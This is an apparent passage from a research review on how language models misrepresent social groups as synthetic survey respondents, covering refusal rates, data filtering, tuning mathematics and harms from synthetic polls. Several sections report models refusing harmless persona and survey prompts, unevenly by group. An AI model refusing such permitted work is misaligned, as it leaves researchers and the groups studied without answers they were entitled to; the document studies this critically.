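Refusals have become less common in newer versions of some model families, but not all. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusals of harmless, Wikipedia-based prompts about social groups fell from 8.87% in Llama 2 7B to 2.80% in Llama 3 8B and 0.53% in Llama 3.1 8B. But on another set of harmless prompts, the rate rose from 6.62% to 17.08%, then fell to 8.61%.

The most recent figures come from *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten models a short biography of the user and asked them questions from national election surveys. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. The older Llama 3.1 8B refused 29.7% of the time, and half of the models refused less than 1% of the time. A high refusal rate isn't in itself unfair, but the Llama models refused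 more often when the biography suggested a conservative user.

These studies used different tasks, so their refusal rates can't be read as a trend. But they show that refusal now depends heavily on the developer, and that researchers can't assume a 2026 model will answer for every group.

### The missing "don't know"

Real people also decline to answer. They skip questions, or say they don't know or have never thought about the matter. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tabulates the unanswered questions among 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies. Synthetic respondents may almost never decline to answer, as in Verasight's housing test with GPT-4o-mini.

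Suppose 30% of a town's residents support a new road, 20% oppose it and 50% don't know. If a model gives every resident an opinion, split in the same ratio as the residents who have one, it will show 60% support. The council would then think most residents wanted the road, although only 30% do. If uncertainty is more common in one group, the model also gives that group's members more opinions they don't hold.

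The evidence for this is limited, since Verasight's result covers one question and an old model. Models can produce such answers in other settings, as Haiku did with voters' names. In a reading test that offered "unknown" as an option, Luz de Araujo and Roth found that GPT-3.5 chose it up to 46 percentage points more often with one persona than with another. But "unknown" there meant that the text didn't settle the question, and recognizing that is a different skill from predicting which people have no opinion.

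### Does refusing protect a group or erase it?

Refusal can spare a group from a caricature. This was the stated reason for some of the refusals that Kamruzzaman and colleagues collected for Black, White and dark-skinned personas, for example that the request "relies on harmful stereotypes about race and cultural understanding". The worry is reasonable, because models often misportray and flatten the groups they do answer for. Few people would want models to treat every persona equally, either. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that models were especially likely to refuse to be Adolf Hitler or a fascist, which they call arguably "a feature not a bug".

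Refusal is arguably a form of erasure because it removes a group from view while others remain. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* describes GPT-5.2's refusals as reinforcing "representational harm through silence". That criticism holds only if the model could have given an answer that was better than silence. Four other models completed the abortion questionnaire for the personas that Llama 3.1 8B refused, which shows that an answer was possible but not that it was a good one.

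Models mostly don't refuse where the risk of stereotyping is greatest, so protection isn't a convincing explanation for their refusals. The risk is the same whether a prompt says "black person" or "african-american person", and it remains when the prompt is in Swahili. Trying to protect people according to their identity can also be patronising. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found that models were more willing to write jokes when the speaker was blind or a janitor, and in some cases less willing when a straight or White speaker was joking about a minority. The paper argues that being lenient treats some speakers as weak and being strict punishes others for who they are.

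Haiku's handling of voters' names gives the best evidence that both readings can be true at once. Pipal and colleagues compared it with a simple tool that guesses race from surnames. Where the tool was right, Haiku labelled 62% of the names and got 98.3% of those correct. Where the tool was wrong, Haiku labelled only 30.5% and got 57.5% of those correct. By declining more often on the harder names, Haiku avoided many mistakes about individuals, but it also left three quarters of Black voters out of the count. A researcher who saw the blanks could have looked for better data on those voters, but deleting the blanks would have led to a large undercount of Black voters.

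## Why are some groups represented better than others?

Unequal refusals explain only part of the difference, because models also answer less accurately for some groups when they do answer. Researchers have looked for causes in the training text, the training methods and the way users collect the models' answers. Some of these causes make a model's answers too uniform for every group, while others make them less accurate for some groups than for others.

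### The text models learn from

Most developers start with a crawl of the open web. A small, active minority of users writes most of the web's content, and according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, people from rich, educated, Western democracies are overrepresented in that minority. Developers then run quality filters, which score each page by how closely it resembles writing the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia. These filters tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Filtering also removes much of the writing in minority dialects and less common languages, partly because programs that identify a page's language are unreliable for those dialects and languages.

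*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examines how African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak, is represented in training text. In general-purpose collections, a classifier found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. Three native speakers read samples from C4, a widely used collection, and judged that 51% of the texts with features of the variety were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the variety on social media. Of 16 filters tested on web text, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream White English.

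A model trained on such documents learns both how Black Americans write and how others imitate them. But the study examined training text, not models' opinions. Many Black Americans write in mainstream English online, so the scarcity of one variety of English doesn't show how much of the text Black people wrote, or that their views are missing from it.

Filters can also remove text that mentions a group. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list of sexual words used by C4's developers had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students read a sample and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Because the study compared only flagged sentences, it doesn't show how much text about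 transgender people a developer would lose overall. The effect depends on the filter. A list of slurs flagged the transgender sentences slightly less often than the cisgender ones, and *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that filters that favor text resembling high-quality documents removed mentions of men most.

Even text that survives filtering rarely states its author's demographic group. Wang and colleagues argue that this is why models misportray groups: a phrase such as "a Black man" appears in text *about* Black men at least as often as in text *by* them, so a persona prompt containing it leads the model towards outsiders' writing. They tested this by replacing the label with a name, such as Darnell Pierre, since authors' names do appear beside their work. Answers for Black men and women often moved closer to what group members had written, though not all the way, while names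 helped less for White men and women. This supports the explanation, but a name can also suggest age or class, which might have caused some of the improvement.

Training text could also explain why Chinese, European and American models rank countries so similarly, if their developers all use much the same text from the web. But developers also copy one another's tuning methods, which could make the rankings similar too.

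### Does the training objective flatten groups?

Wang and colleagues blame flattening on cross-entropy, the quantity that developers minimise in the first stage of training. They argue that it favours the likeliest continuation and so discourages variety, but the mathematics doesn't support this. Let $p(y)$ be the share of training passages that continue with answer $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the model gives to $y$. Then

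$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{fixed by the text}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{KL(p\,\|\,q)\;\ge\;0}$$

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero only when the model's distribution is identical to the text's. Cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the model gives every answer, including minority views, the same share it has in the text. If 60% of passages continue with "yes" and 40% with "no", a model that assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40% has a cross-entropy of 0.673. A model that assigns 95% and 5% has a higher cross-entropy of 1.229.

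Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turn this into a limit on how flat a model can be. They measure variety by the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a 60/40 split it is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, and for a 95/5 split it is about 0.91. They prove that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{KL(p\,\|\,q)}$$

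so a model whose cross-entropy is close to the minimum can't have much less variety than its data.

They also trained four small chatbot models on answers to three large surveys, with each respondent's demographic group in the prompt. Before training, three of the models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real members of a group did. After about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human rate on every survey. The fourth model started with about the right amount of variety, but its answers became much less varied after a small amount of training data and recovered with more. Too little data can therefore cause flattening, but cross-entropy training with enough data removed it. This test measures only variety, so a model that reversed a 60/40 split would get the same result as one that reproduced it correctly.

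A model can also match its training text perfectly and still give a narrow picture of a group. If a prompt specifies only "a woman", the answer depends on which women wrote the relevant text. Suppose a group has two subgroups of equal size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other support a policy, so overall support is 50%. If members of the first subgroup wrote 90% of the text, a model with the lowest possible cross-entropy would show support of 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%.

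Another cause of flattening affects any method that predicts people's answers from a few facts about them. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models' answers had between 67% and 85% of the variance of real ones. Predictions from a random forest, a standard statistical method that involves no web text or preference tuning, had 72%. All the methods came close to the real variance on partisan questions and fell far short on questions of personal judgement, which a person's known characteristics presumably predict less well.

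Always choosing the most likely answer narrows the range of answers further. Sampling answers according to their probabilities avoids this. Users can add variety by raising the temperature $T$, which replaces each probability $q$ with $q^{1/T}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 2, a 95/5 split becomes about 81/19, but no temperature changes which answer is most likely. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, it began to write nonsense, yet its answers still varied less than people's on three of the four measures.

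### How preference tuning changes the odds

Preference tuning, unlike cross-entropy training, doesn't aim to reproduce a distribution of answers. In the standard method, the developer adjusts the model to earn a high score from a reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the new probability, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short solution. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities adding up to one, then set the derivative for each answer to zero:

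$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a base model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, the reward for "yes" is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of "yes" start at 60/40, or 1.5. Tuning multiplies them by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4, which raises them to about 11 to 1, so the tuned model answers "yes" about 92% of the time.

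The raters needn't have been nearly so one-sided. Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the share of raters who prefer "yes" is

$$\frac{e^{r(\text{yes})}}{e^{r(\text{yes})} + e^{r(\text{no})}}$$

A reward gap of 1 means that about 73% of raters preferred "yes". The tuned model's 92% is higher than both the base model's 60% and the raters' 73%.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Without the penalty, the model gives the majority's answer every time, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. With the penalty, the model matches the raters' split only if $\beta$ is 1 and the base model was evenly divided. Otherwise, any lean in the base model carries over. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which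 minority preferences almost disappear, "preference collapse".

The same process can make a model less accurate for one group than for another. In the table below, the base model correctly estimates how many people in each of two groups say yes. The reward for "yes" is higher by 1 whichever group the prompt names.

| Model | Yes, group A | Yes, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
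| Tuned, $\beta$ = 1 | 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| Tuned, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 92% | 83% | 9 points |

With $\beta$ at 0.5, tuning narrows the gap between the groups, but it makes the figure 32 points too high for group A and 43 points too high for group B, which disagrees with the raters. More preference data wouldn't correct these errors, because they come from the objective. A reward model that judged each answer by how well it fitted the persona might avoid them. In practice, developers often stop training before the model reaches the solution in the formula.

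### Whose preferences, and from which options?

The table shows why it matters who the raters are. The raters in Durmus and colleagues' study were mainly North American and roughly matched the US census. This made them a reasonable sample of Americans, but people elsewhere had almost no influence on the reward.

Raters can also choose only among the replies they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that answers from Llama 3.3 70B overwhelmingly expressed what the World Values Survey calls self-expression values, such as tolerance and personal freedom, rather than values centred on security. Raters who wanted something else often had no such reply to pick, which biased the recorded preferences.

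Skobelev and colleagues also point to research suggesting that raters tend to prefer replies the base model was already likely to produce, even when the alternatives are equally correct, so tuning can reinforce conventional answers. They cite further research suggesting that when raters judge by different standards, fitting one reward function to all their ratings amounts to a Borda count. This voting rule ranks options by how often they beat the others, and the resulting score doesn't record that the raters disagreed.

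### What tuning has done in practice

There is good evidence that tuning makes models' writing less varied. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites Yang and Holtzman's finding that the number of plausible next steps in a text falls from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 in tuned ones. But the loss doesn't always occur at the same stage or on every task. Skobelev and colleagues cite work in which some model families lost most of their variety while learning from example replies, and others lost it during preference tuning. They also cite a study in which preference tuning made summaries less varied but hardly changed the variety of replies to general instructions.

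For survey answers, a narrower distribution can be an improvement. In SimBench, Hu and colleagues found that tuning helped unless people were quite divided. It began to do harm at an entropy of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a split of about 76/24 on a yes-or-no question. They estimate that narrower answers lowered tuned models' scores by 1.74 points on average, while other effects of tuning, probably including better understanding of instructions, raised them by 6.46. These estimates may partly reflect the different ways of collecting answers from base and tuned models.

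Preserving variety in a model's answers isn't enough to make it accurate. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from psychology experiments, kept the base model's ability to match divided opinion but scored only 8.54 on SimBench, compared with 16.56 for the ordinary tuned version of the same model.

The evidence that tuning changes *whose* opinions a model gives is more mixed. Durmus and colleagues expected the amount of preference tuning to affect which populations their model resembled, but they report in a footnote that they found no strong effect. This doesn't contradict the SimBench result, because tuning can make a model's answers more uniform without changing which country they are closest to. If the base model already favours American answers and American raters reward them, tuning may leave the ranking of countries mostly unchanged. Santurkar and colleagues found that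 tuning changed which groups OpenAI's models matched best but made little difference to AI21's.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* tested how safety training affects the accuracy of survey answers, using versions of three models with that training disabled. Without it, OpenAI's gpt-oss was 6.1 percentage points less accurate and Gemma 3 was 2.3 points less accurate, while Qwen3.5 hardly changed. Safety training therefore doesn't seem to be a general cause of inaccurate answers.

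### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model may contain useful information about a group and still answer badly on its behalf. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three models predict the opinions of people in 66 countries and regions. For each question, the models stated a percentage for each option and separately chose a single answer. On 37% of questions, the option with the highest stated percentage wasn't the one the model was most likely to choose. A user could therefore check a model's stated percentages, find them accurate, and then get different opinions from its synthetic respondents.

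The stated percentages were closer than the option probabilities to those populations' answers in the World Values Survey. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they averaged 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the model, against 0.77 to 0.80 for the option probabilities. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because the two methods were about equally good at identifying the most popular answer. The stated percentages did better mainly because they were more spread out, which can itself produce a good score. With no country named, OLMo 3.1 32B's percentages matched Mongolia's answers better than those of all but one other country, although its training text included almost no Mongolian. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian opinion being spread almost evenly across the options.

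*Readable, Faithful, Used* looked for information about groups inside the language model Mistral 7B. For 169 combinations of characteristics, such as Asian Hindus or young Democrats, the study compared differences in the groups' real answers to Pew surveys with differences in the model's internal activity when a prompt described each group. In the best locations in the model, the two sets of differences had a correlation of up to 0.63, after a correction for having searched more than a thousand locations. This means the model roughly represented which groups think alike. The correspondence was good for age, party, education and income but poor for combinations of race and religion, where the correlation was between 0.21 and 0.32 and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

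The model made little use of this map. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt barely changed its answers, and copying internal activity from one group's prompt into another's had a clear effect only for identities that combined race with political ideology. That combination had one of the weaker maps, so having a good map didn't mean the model used it. A simple statistical program that read the internal activity directly came 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did.

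However, the information in the model's internal activity was too coarse to replace a survey. It hardly showed which groups agreed most with a given statement, and averaging the *other* groups' real answers to a question gave a much better estimate of a group's answer. The copying experiment covered only one small model, but the maps also appeared in a second model family. There, further training on 10 billion words and word fragments of human behaviour data barely changed the map or the accuracy of the answers.

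The Mistral model was a base model, so these results also show that a lack of difference between groups can begin before preference tuning. The tuned version responded only slightly more to a change of identity.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

The method of collecting answers is the cause with the strongest evidence, because researchers can change it while keeping the model and the question the same. When Meister and colleagues did this with GPT-4, the average distance between its answers and those of real groups fell by more than half when it stated percentages. This helps explain why results are too narrow, but it explains less about why they are worse for particular groups.

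The derivation shows how preference tuning can concentrate a model's answers, and comparisons of base and tuned models mostly support this. There is less evidence that tuning always moves models towards the same groups.

Several recent models state one distribution but answer according to another, so their failure to use available information is well documented. The explanation of what happens inside the model is less certain because it relies heavily on evidence from Mistral 7B.

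Training text is the most natural explanation for why models serve some groups worse than others, but most of the evidence is indirect. Audits show whose writing is scarce and what filters remove, but they don't show how these gaps affect a model's answers. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without a group's own writing and compare how accurately they answer for that group.

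Cross-entropy loss on its own is the least well-supported explanation for uneven representation. Minimising it favours an accurate spread of answers, and Skobelev and colleagues used it to restore variety that their models had lacked.

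## How can misrepresentation harm a group or a country?

A wrong answer about a group usually has to reach someone before it can do harm. A campaign may act on it, a chatbot user may believe it, an organisation may accept it instead of asking the group, or a researcher may publish it as a finding. The strength of the evidence for these routes varies a good deal. Below, a step is called **shown** if someone has observed it, **plausible** if known facts make it likely but nobody has observed it, and **speculative** if it rests mainly on argument.

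### Decisions based on synthetic respondents

American political campaigns already use simulated voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican campaigns using Aaru, a company that builds AI agents to represent an area's voters and then polls them, for instance about President Trump's handling of an issue. Republicans who have used it say that it models an area's voters well and costs much less than a poll. Campaigns also use Aaru to predict how voters will respond to an advertisement, and they load news stories into a platform called MiroFish to forecast how an event such as the end of the Iran war might change what voters do.

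*Before It Goes Public* (September 2026), from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, describes Echo, a tool that lets officials paste in a draft announcement and read how AI personas of various Singaporeans might react. The agency built the personas from transcripts of real focus groups, and it warns officials that the replies are "hypotheses, not conclusions". Its example is a draft about a $2 billion scheme to help employers raise the pay of people earning up to $3,000 a month. The persona of a small-business owner objected to the cost and the regulatory burden, and a "critical intellectual" asked what would change once the money ran out. Neither persona represents the low-paid workers themselves, so even a cautious tool prepares officials only for objections from the people someone chose to simulate.

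Evidence of use in British government is thinner. Ben Warner, a former data adviser to Boris Johnson, co-founded Electric Twin, which sells synthetic audiences and advertises 96% accuracy, a single figure that doesn't show accuracy for particular groups. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, he says he would like to help government but finds it very hard to sell to. *Synthetic Research is Happening*, from the PSC, a consultancy for public services, is more definite. It reports that the PSC generates personas from real interviews to help teams test ideas, and that *The Times* has built synthetic focus groups from subscriber data. The PSC has also suggested creating "composite representatives" of the groups that respond to public consultations. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that governments are increasingly turning to such tools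 but names no agency that uses them.

Simulated answers have also been reported in the news as public opinion. *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026), by the American think tank Heartland Forward, reported that 52.6% of Americans trust physicians and 52.1% trust nurses. Heartland Forward said in the same document that Aaru had simulated thousands of individuals, and that this method avoids the bias and fatigue of ordinary polling. Axios then reported the results as the views of American adults, and had to correct the story to say that Aaru is a simulation firm (Tangermann, *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*).

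Black women in the United States die of pregnancy-related causes at roughly three times the rate of White women, so a health department would want to know how much Black women trust their doctors. A synthetic poll that erased differences between groups, as the models in Ratto's study sometimes did, could hide a gap in that trust.

No published case seems to show that a wrong estimate for a group changed a decision, but a hypothetical example can show how one might. Suppose a Republican campaign can afford 10,000 calls to either Black voters or another group, and considers anyone who doesn't disapprove of Trump persuadable. Its synthetic poll is accurate for the other group but overstates Black voters' disapproval by 15 points, as large an error as FlowingData reports for them.

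| Voters | Real disapproval | Synthetic disapproval | Really open to persuasion | Open according to the synthetic poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 68% | 83% | 32% | 17% |
| Other group | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

With accurate figures, the campaign would call Black voters and could expect to reach 3,200 people open to its message. Relying on the synthetic poll, it calls the other group and reaches 2,500. The campaign reaches 700 fewer potential supporters, and Black voters lose the attention of a party that had good reason to court them. Because the campaign never calls these voters, it also doesn't learn from them that it misjudged them.

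The damage depends on how easy the resulting decision is to undo. In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the researcher Claudio Novelli contrasts internal brainstorming, where an error does little harm, with a party's decision whether to enter an alliance. He adds that the unusual people whom models reproduce badly can matter a lot in politics because they influence others.

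People in other countries may be particularly exposed to misrepresentation. A company may still interview customers in its home market but simulate foreign customers, who would be slower and more expensive to reach. Its staff would also be less likely to notice a caricature of Jordanians, for example, than a caricature of people in their own country.

Synthetic respondents are known to be used, and to produce large errors for some groups. It is plausible, though not shown, that these errors have led to worse decisions about those groups. Campaigns and companies rarely publish the reasons for their choices, so such cases could be fairly common without outsiders knowing.

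### Influence on the people who use a model

A model can also affect a group by changing what its users think or write. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had a GPT-3-based writing assistant set up to suggest text for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it was good for society. The assistants also shifted the opinions people gave in a survey afterwards.

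Later experiments found similar effects in politics. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025), Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot while forming views on policies and dividing up a city's budget. Participants moved towards the chatbot's politics even when they held opposing views. Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris in conversations with likely Trump voters, who then moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

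In all three studies, the researchers made the model take a side. An ordinary chatbot asked about unmarried sex or military rule argues less insistently, so one conversation would probably have a smaller effect. But people may have hundreds of conversations, and there is little evidence on how the effects add up or how long they last.

Ordinary models change how people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) studied 118 people from India and the United States who wrote about subjects such as food and festivals, some with suggestions from a commercial model and some without. With suggestions, the Indians' writing became more like the Americans'. The Indians kept about 25% of the suggestions and the Americans about 19%, yet the tool sped up the Americans' writing more.

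This is an unusual kind of misportrayal because the group's own members write the text. An Indian describing a festival at home may accept suggested phrases that explain it as a foreigner would, and readers will take the result for an insider's account. The study shows the shift in style, but it is harder to say whether Indians lose anything by it, since some of them may want to write for Americans.

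None of these experiments tested whether a model's portrayal of a group changes what people believe about that group, which is the effect that matters most for representational harm. The nearest evidence comes from *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw image search errors that reinforced gender stereotypes, violated them or had nothing to do with them. Errors that reinforced stereotypes felt more harmful, especially to women, but hardly changed participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

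So brief exposure can hurt people without persuading anyone. Chien and Danks would count this as harm, because their account includes changes in feeling. The result also weakens the common argument that biased outputs spread prejudice, at least when exposure lasts only a few minutes. Survey answers might plausibly persuade more than pictures do, because they are presented as what a group thinks, but this is untested. An experiment could show some people a model's figure for Russian disapproval of unmarried sex, show others the real figure, and then ask both groups what they think of Russians.

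### Who may speak for a group?

Even if a synthetic survey gets every figure right, members of the group could still complain that nobody asked them. Philosophers have developed versions of this complaint about human speakers, but their accounts apply only partly to models.

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), Linda Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how audiences receive them. She writes that privileged people often reinforce the oppression of less privileged people by speaking for them. But she rejects the conclusion that people should speak only for themselves, because silence can mean abandoning people who need support. She asks would-be speakers to examine why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, stay accountable for it, and look at its effects.

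A language model has no motives that it could examine, and it can't be held accountable. The person who prompts it and uses its replies could meet most of Alcoff's conditions on its behalf, but even they would find the condition about the speaker's position difficult, because nobody can say what position a model speaks from.

For *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 researchers who specialise in interviews to repeat one of their own past interviews with GPT-4 playing the participant, and to compare the two. Many of the researchers were surprised that the model raised the same themes as their participants had. After more questions, they began to notice problems. One, who studies how workers see the software that manages them, found that the simulated worker listed benefits that managers believed in but workers seldom experienced. Another pointed out that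 answers about driving for Uber would depend on whether the model had learned from a drivers' forum or from Uber's own testimonials, and a user can't find out which.

Asking a model to play a member of a group can distort how it portrays that group. One researcher had a model play a student just admitted to an elite American university. When the prompt gave no further details, the student described good resources and strong family support. When the prompt made the student a low-income Latina from Texas, the answers focused on what her community lacked and, in the researcher's view, overlooked its strengths.

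Real participants also disputed questions and sometimes declined to answer them, which the model rarely did. One researcher had assumed that ride-hailing apps told drivers little, but some drivers said they got all the information they needed. The model tended to accept whatever a question implied. When a model answers for a group, the group can't object to the questions and so has less say in what a survey finds, even if the model predicts the group's answers perfectly.

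The study has clear limits. The researchers who took part were all volunteers in the United States, most were academics, and synthetic participants threaten the kind of work they do. The people portrayed did not take part, so the study reports what researchers believe would offend or misrepresent them. The researchers saw some acceptable uses but did not agree on any. They suggested that a model might help test interview questions or spare people from reliving traumatic experiences, and one would rather interview a simulated hate group than a real one.

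Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes wrongs done to people "as knowers". In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Fricker's main example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that disbelieves a Black defendant. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to make sense of their own experience because society has no shared concept for it, as women did before there was a term for sexual harassment.

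A synthetic survey doesn't fit the first definition neatly, because nobody has spoken and been disbelieved. Fricker also discusses a pre-emptive form, in which people are never asked because of prejudice. A company that replaces all its interviews to save money doesn't fit that form either, since it ignores everyone alike. That form fits better if an organisation interviews some groups and simulates others. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites scholars who recommend models for small minorities and other hard-to-reach groups. The motive may be cost, but past prejudice can explain why a group is hard to reach. One of the researchers in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, who works with deaf people, feared that simulating them would erode trust in research among communities already wary of misrepresentation.

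The second definition raises a different problem, because a model learns from existing text and can't easily supply words that a group has not yet written down. In one researcher's study of remote learning, students introduced their own terms, which he then adopted. Simulated students might have answered his questions well without giving him those terms.

Wendy Salkin's *Speaking for Others* (2024) is about informal political representatives, people who speak for a group without having been elected. On her account, someone becomes such a representative when an audience treats them as one, even if the group never agreed to it or the person never wanted the role. Martin Luther King Jr. came to speak for the Black residents of Montgomery in this way. Salkin thinks informal representation can be very valuable to people who lack formal representatives. But informal representatives can influence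 how others treat the group, so they have duties to it, such as consulting its members and accepting their criticism.

Aaru's simulation came close to meeting Salkin's condition for becoming a representative when journalists reported its output as the views of Americans. But it couldn't take on a representative's duties. Unless the organisations that publish such results accept those duties, the simulation has a representative's influence and nobody owes the group anything in return. A group could conceivably authorise a model to speak for it by supplying the data and approving the answers, but the users described above don't report any such authorisation. Singapore's focus groups supplied material for Echo, which is a weaker form of involvement.

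In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues try to measure part of this problem. They say epistemic injustice arises when models systematically misrepresent certain groups as sources of knowledge. They compared how 193 people and five freely downloadable models rated 50 social groups, each a combination of identities. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and rated White, cisgender, heterosexual men more positively.

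The average Wasserstein distance between the models' ratings and human ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32, which reflects how much people's ratings differed from one trait to another. Khan and colleagues also calculated a "fidelity parity ratio" to test whether the models match people about equally well for different groups. They set the pass mark at four-fifths, a threshold also used in American employment law, where hiring one group at less than 80% of another's rate can be evidence of discrimination. All five models fell below it for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

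These results are good evidence that the models misrepresent some groups more than others, but weaker evidence of epistemic injustice. The raters gave their own opinions of the groups, so the study compares one set of outside opinions with another. It doesn't test whether anyone gave a group's own testimony less weight. People may also hide their prejudices in a survey, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, a researcher who used the models to study stereotypes would overestimate how harshly people are willing to judge Black transgender women, and publishing that overestimate could do harm.

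When researchers use a language model to simulate people, those people lose the chance to object, refuse or correct the questions, because the method leaves them out. This plausibly wrongs them if they would otherwise have had a say. The case that it wrongs them is weak if the research would not otherwise have been done.

### Synthetic answers in the record

Synthetic answers can enter published data and outlast the decision they were made for. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* describes a poll in which the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, making the agents 23% of the combined sample. If half of the people and 80% of the agents supported a policy, the combined result would be 57% support. Counting the agents as people would also shrink the margin of error from about 5.1 points to 4.4, even though no more people had been surveyed. The polling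 site 50+1 (2026), which excludes synthetic polls from its collection, came across this one and an Aaru simulation in the same week of March 2026.

Academic findings face a similar risk. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), Allen Porter's article for campaign professionals, summarises a comparison of answers generated by a language model with human answers from the American National Election Studies. In the synthetic data, 48% of the estimated relationships between variables differed significantly from those in the human data, and nearly a third of those pointed the opposite way. The results also changed when the researchers repeated the comparison after an update to the model.

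Models can also produce effects that don't exist among people. *Plausible but Not Valid* gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third. None appeared in the human data, but four were statistically significant in the synthetic data. A statistical model trained on the synthetic answers also predicted real employees' answers less accurately than guessing the average would have.

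A false finding about a group could guide policy for years, but a careful researcher may still learn something from a simulation. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) repeated an experiment on how people judge the accuracy of political headlines. Some models reproduced the direction of the human effects but were less reliable about the size of those effects and how much they varied between groups. A researcher could reasonably use such a model to choose what to study, but should be much warier of using it to conclude that an intervention works equally well for everyone. *AI All The Way Down* argues more broadly that a weakness in one project can impede a whole field when many researchers repeat it.

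Synthetic answers can also enter surveys without the researchers' knowledge. The OECD's *AI-Generated Survey Responses Undermine Public Opinion Polls in the US* (2025) summarises work at Dartmouth in which models completed online surveys undetected.

A model's published answers may become training text for later models. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) describes a loop in which models learn from what people write, people make decisions with the models' help, and those decisions shape what the next models learn. It warns that behaviour may become more uniform, but presents this as a possibility to investigate.

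A simple calculation shows what the loop could do to a minority view. Let $h$ be the view's share of human writing on a subject, $f$ the fraction of new training text that comes from models, and $k$ the fraction of the view's share that a model reproduces. The share in the training text, $s$, then changes from one generation to the next as follows:

$$s_{t+1} = (1-f)\,h + f\,k\,s_t$$

Suppose 30% of human writers hold a view, and models express it half as often as it appears in their training text. A model trained only on human writing would express it 15% of the time. If models produce 40% of each later generation's training text, the view's share of that text falls from 30% to 24% and then levels off at 22.5%, so models express it about 11% of the time. Training on model output makes the original error worse, but fresh human writing keeps the view from disappearing. If models produced all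 the text, the view's share would halve with every generation.

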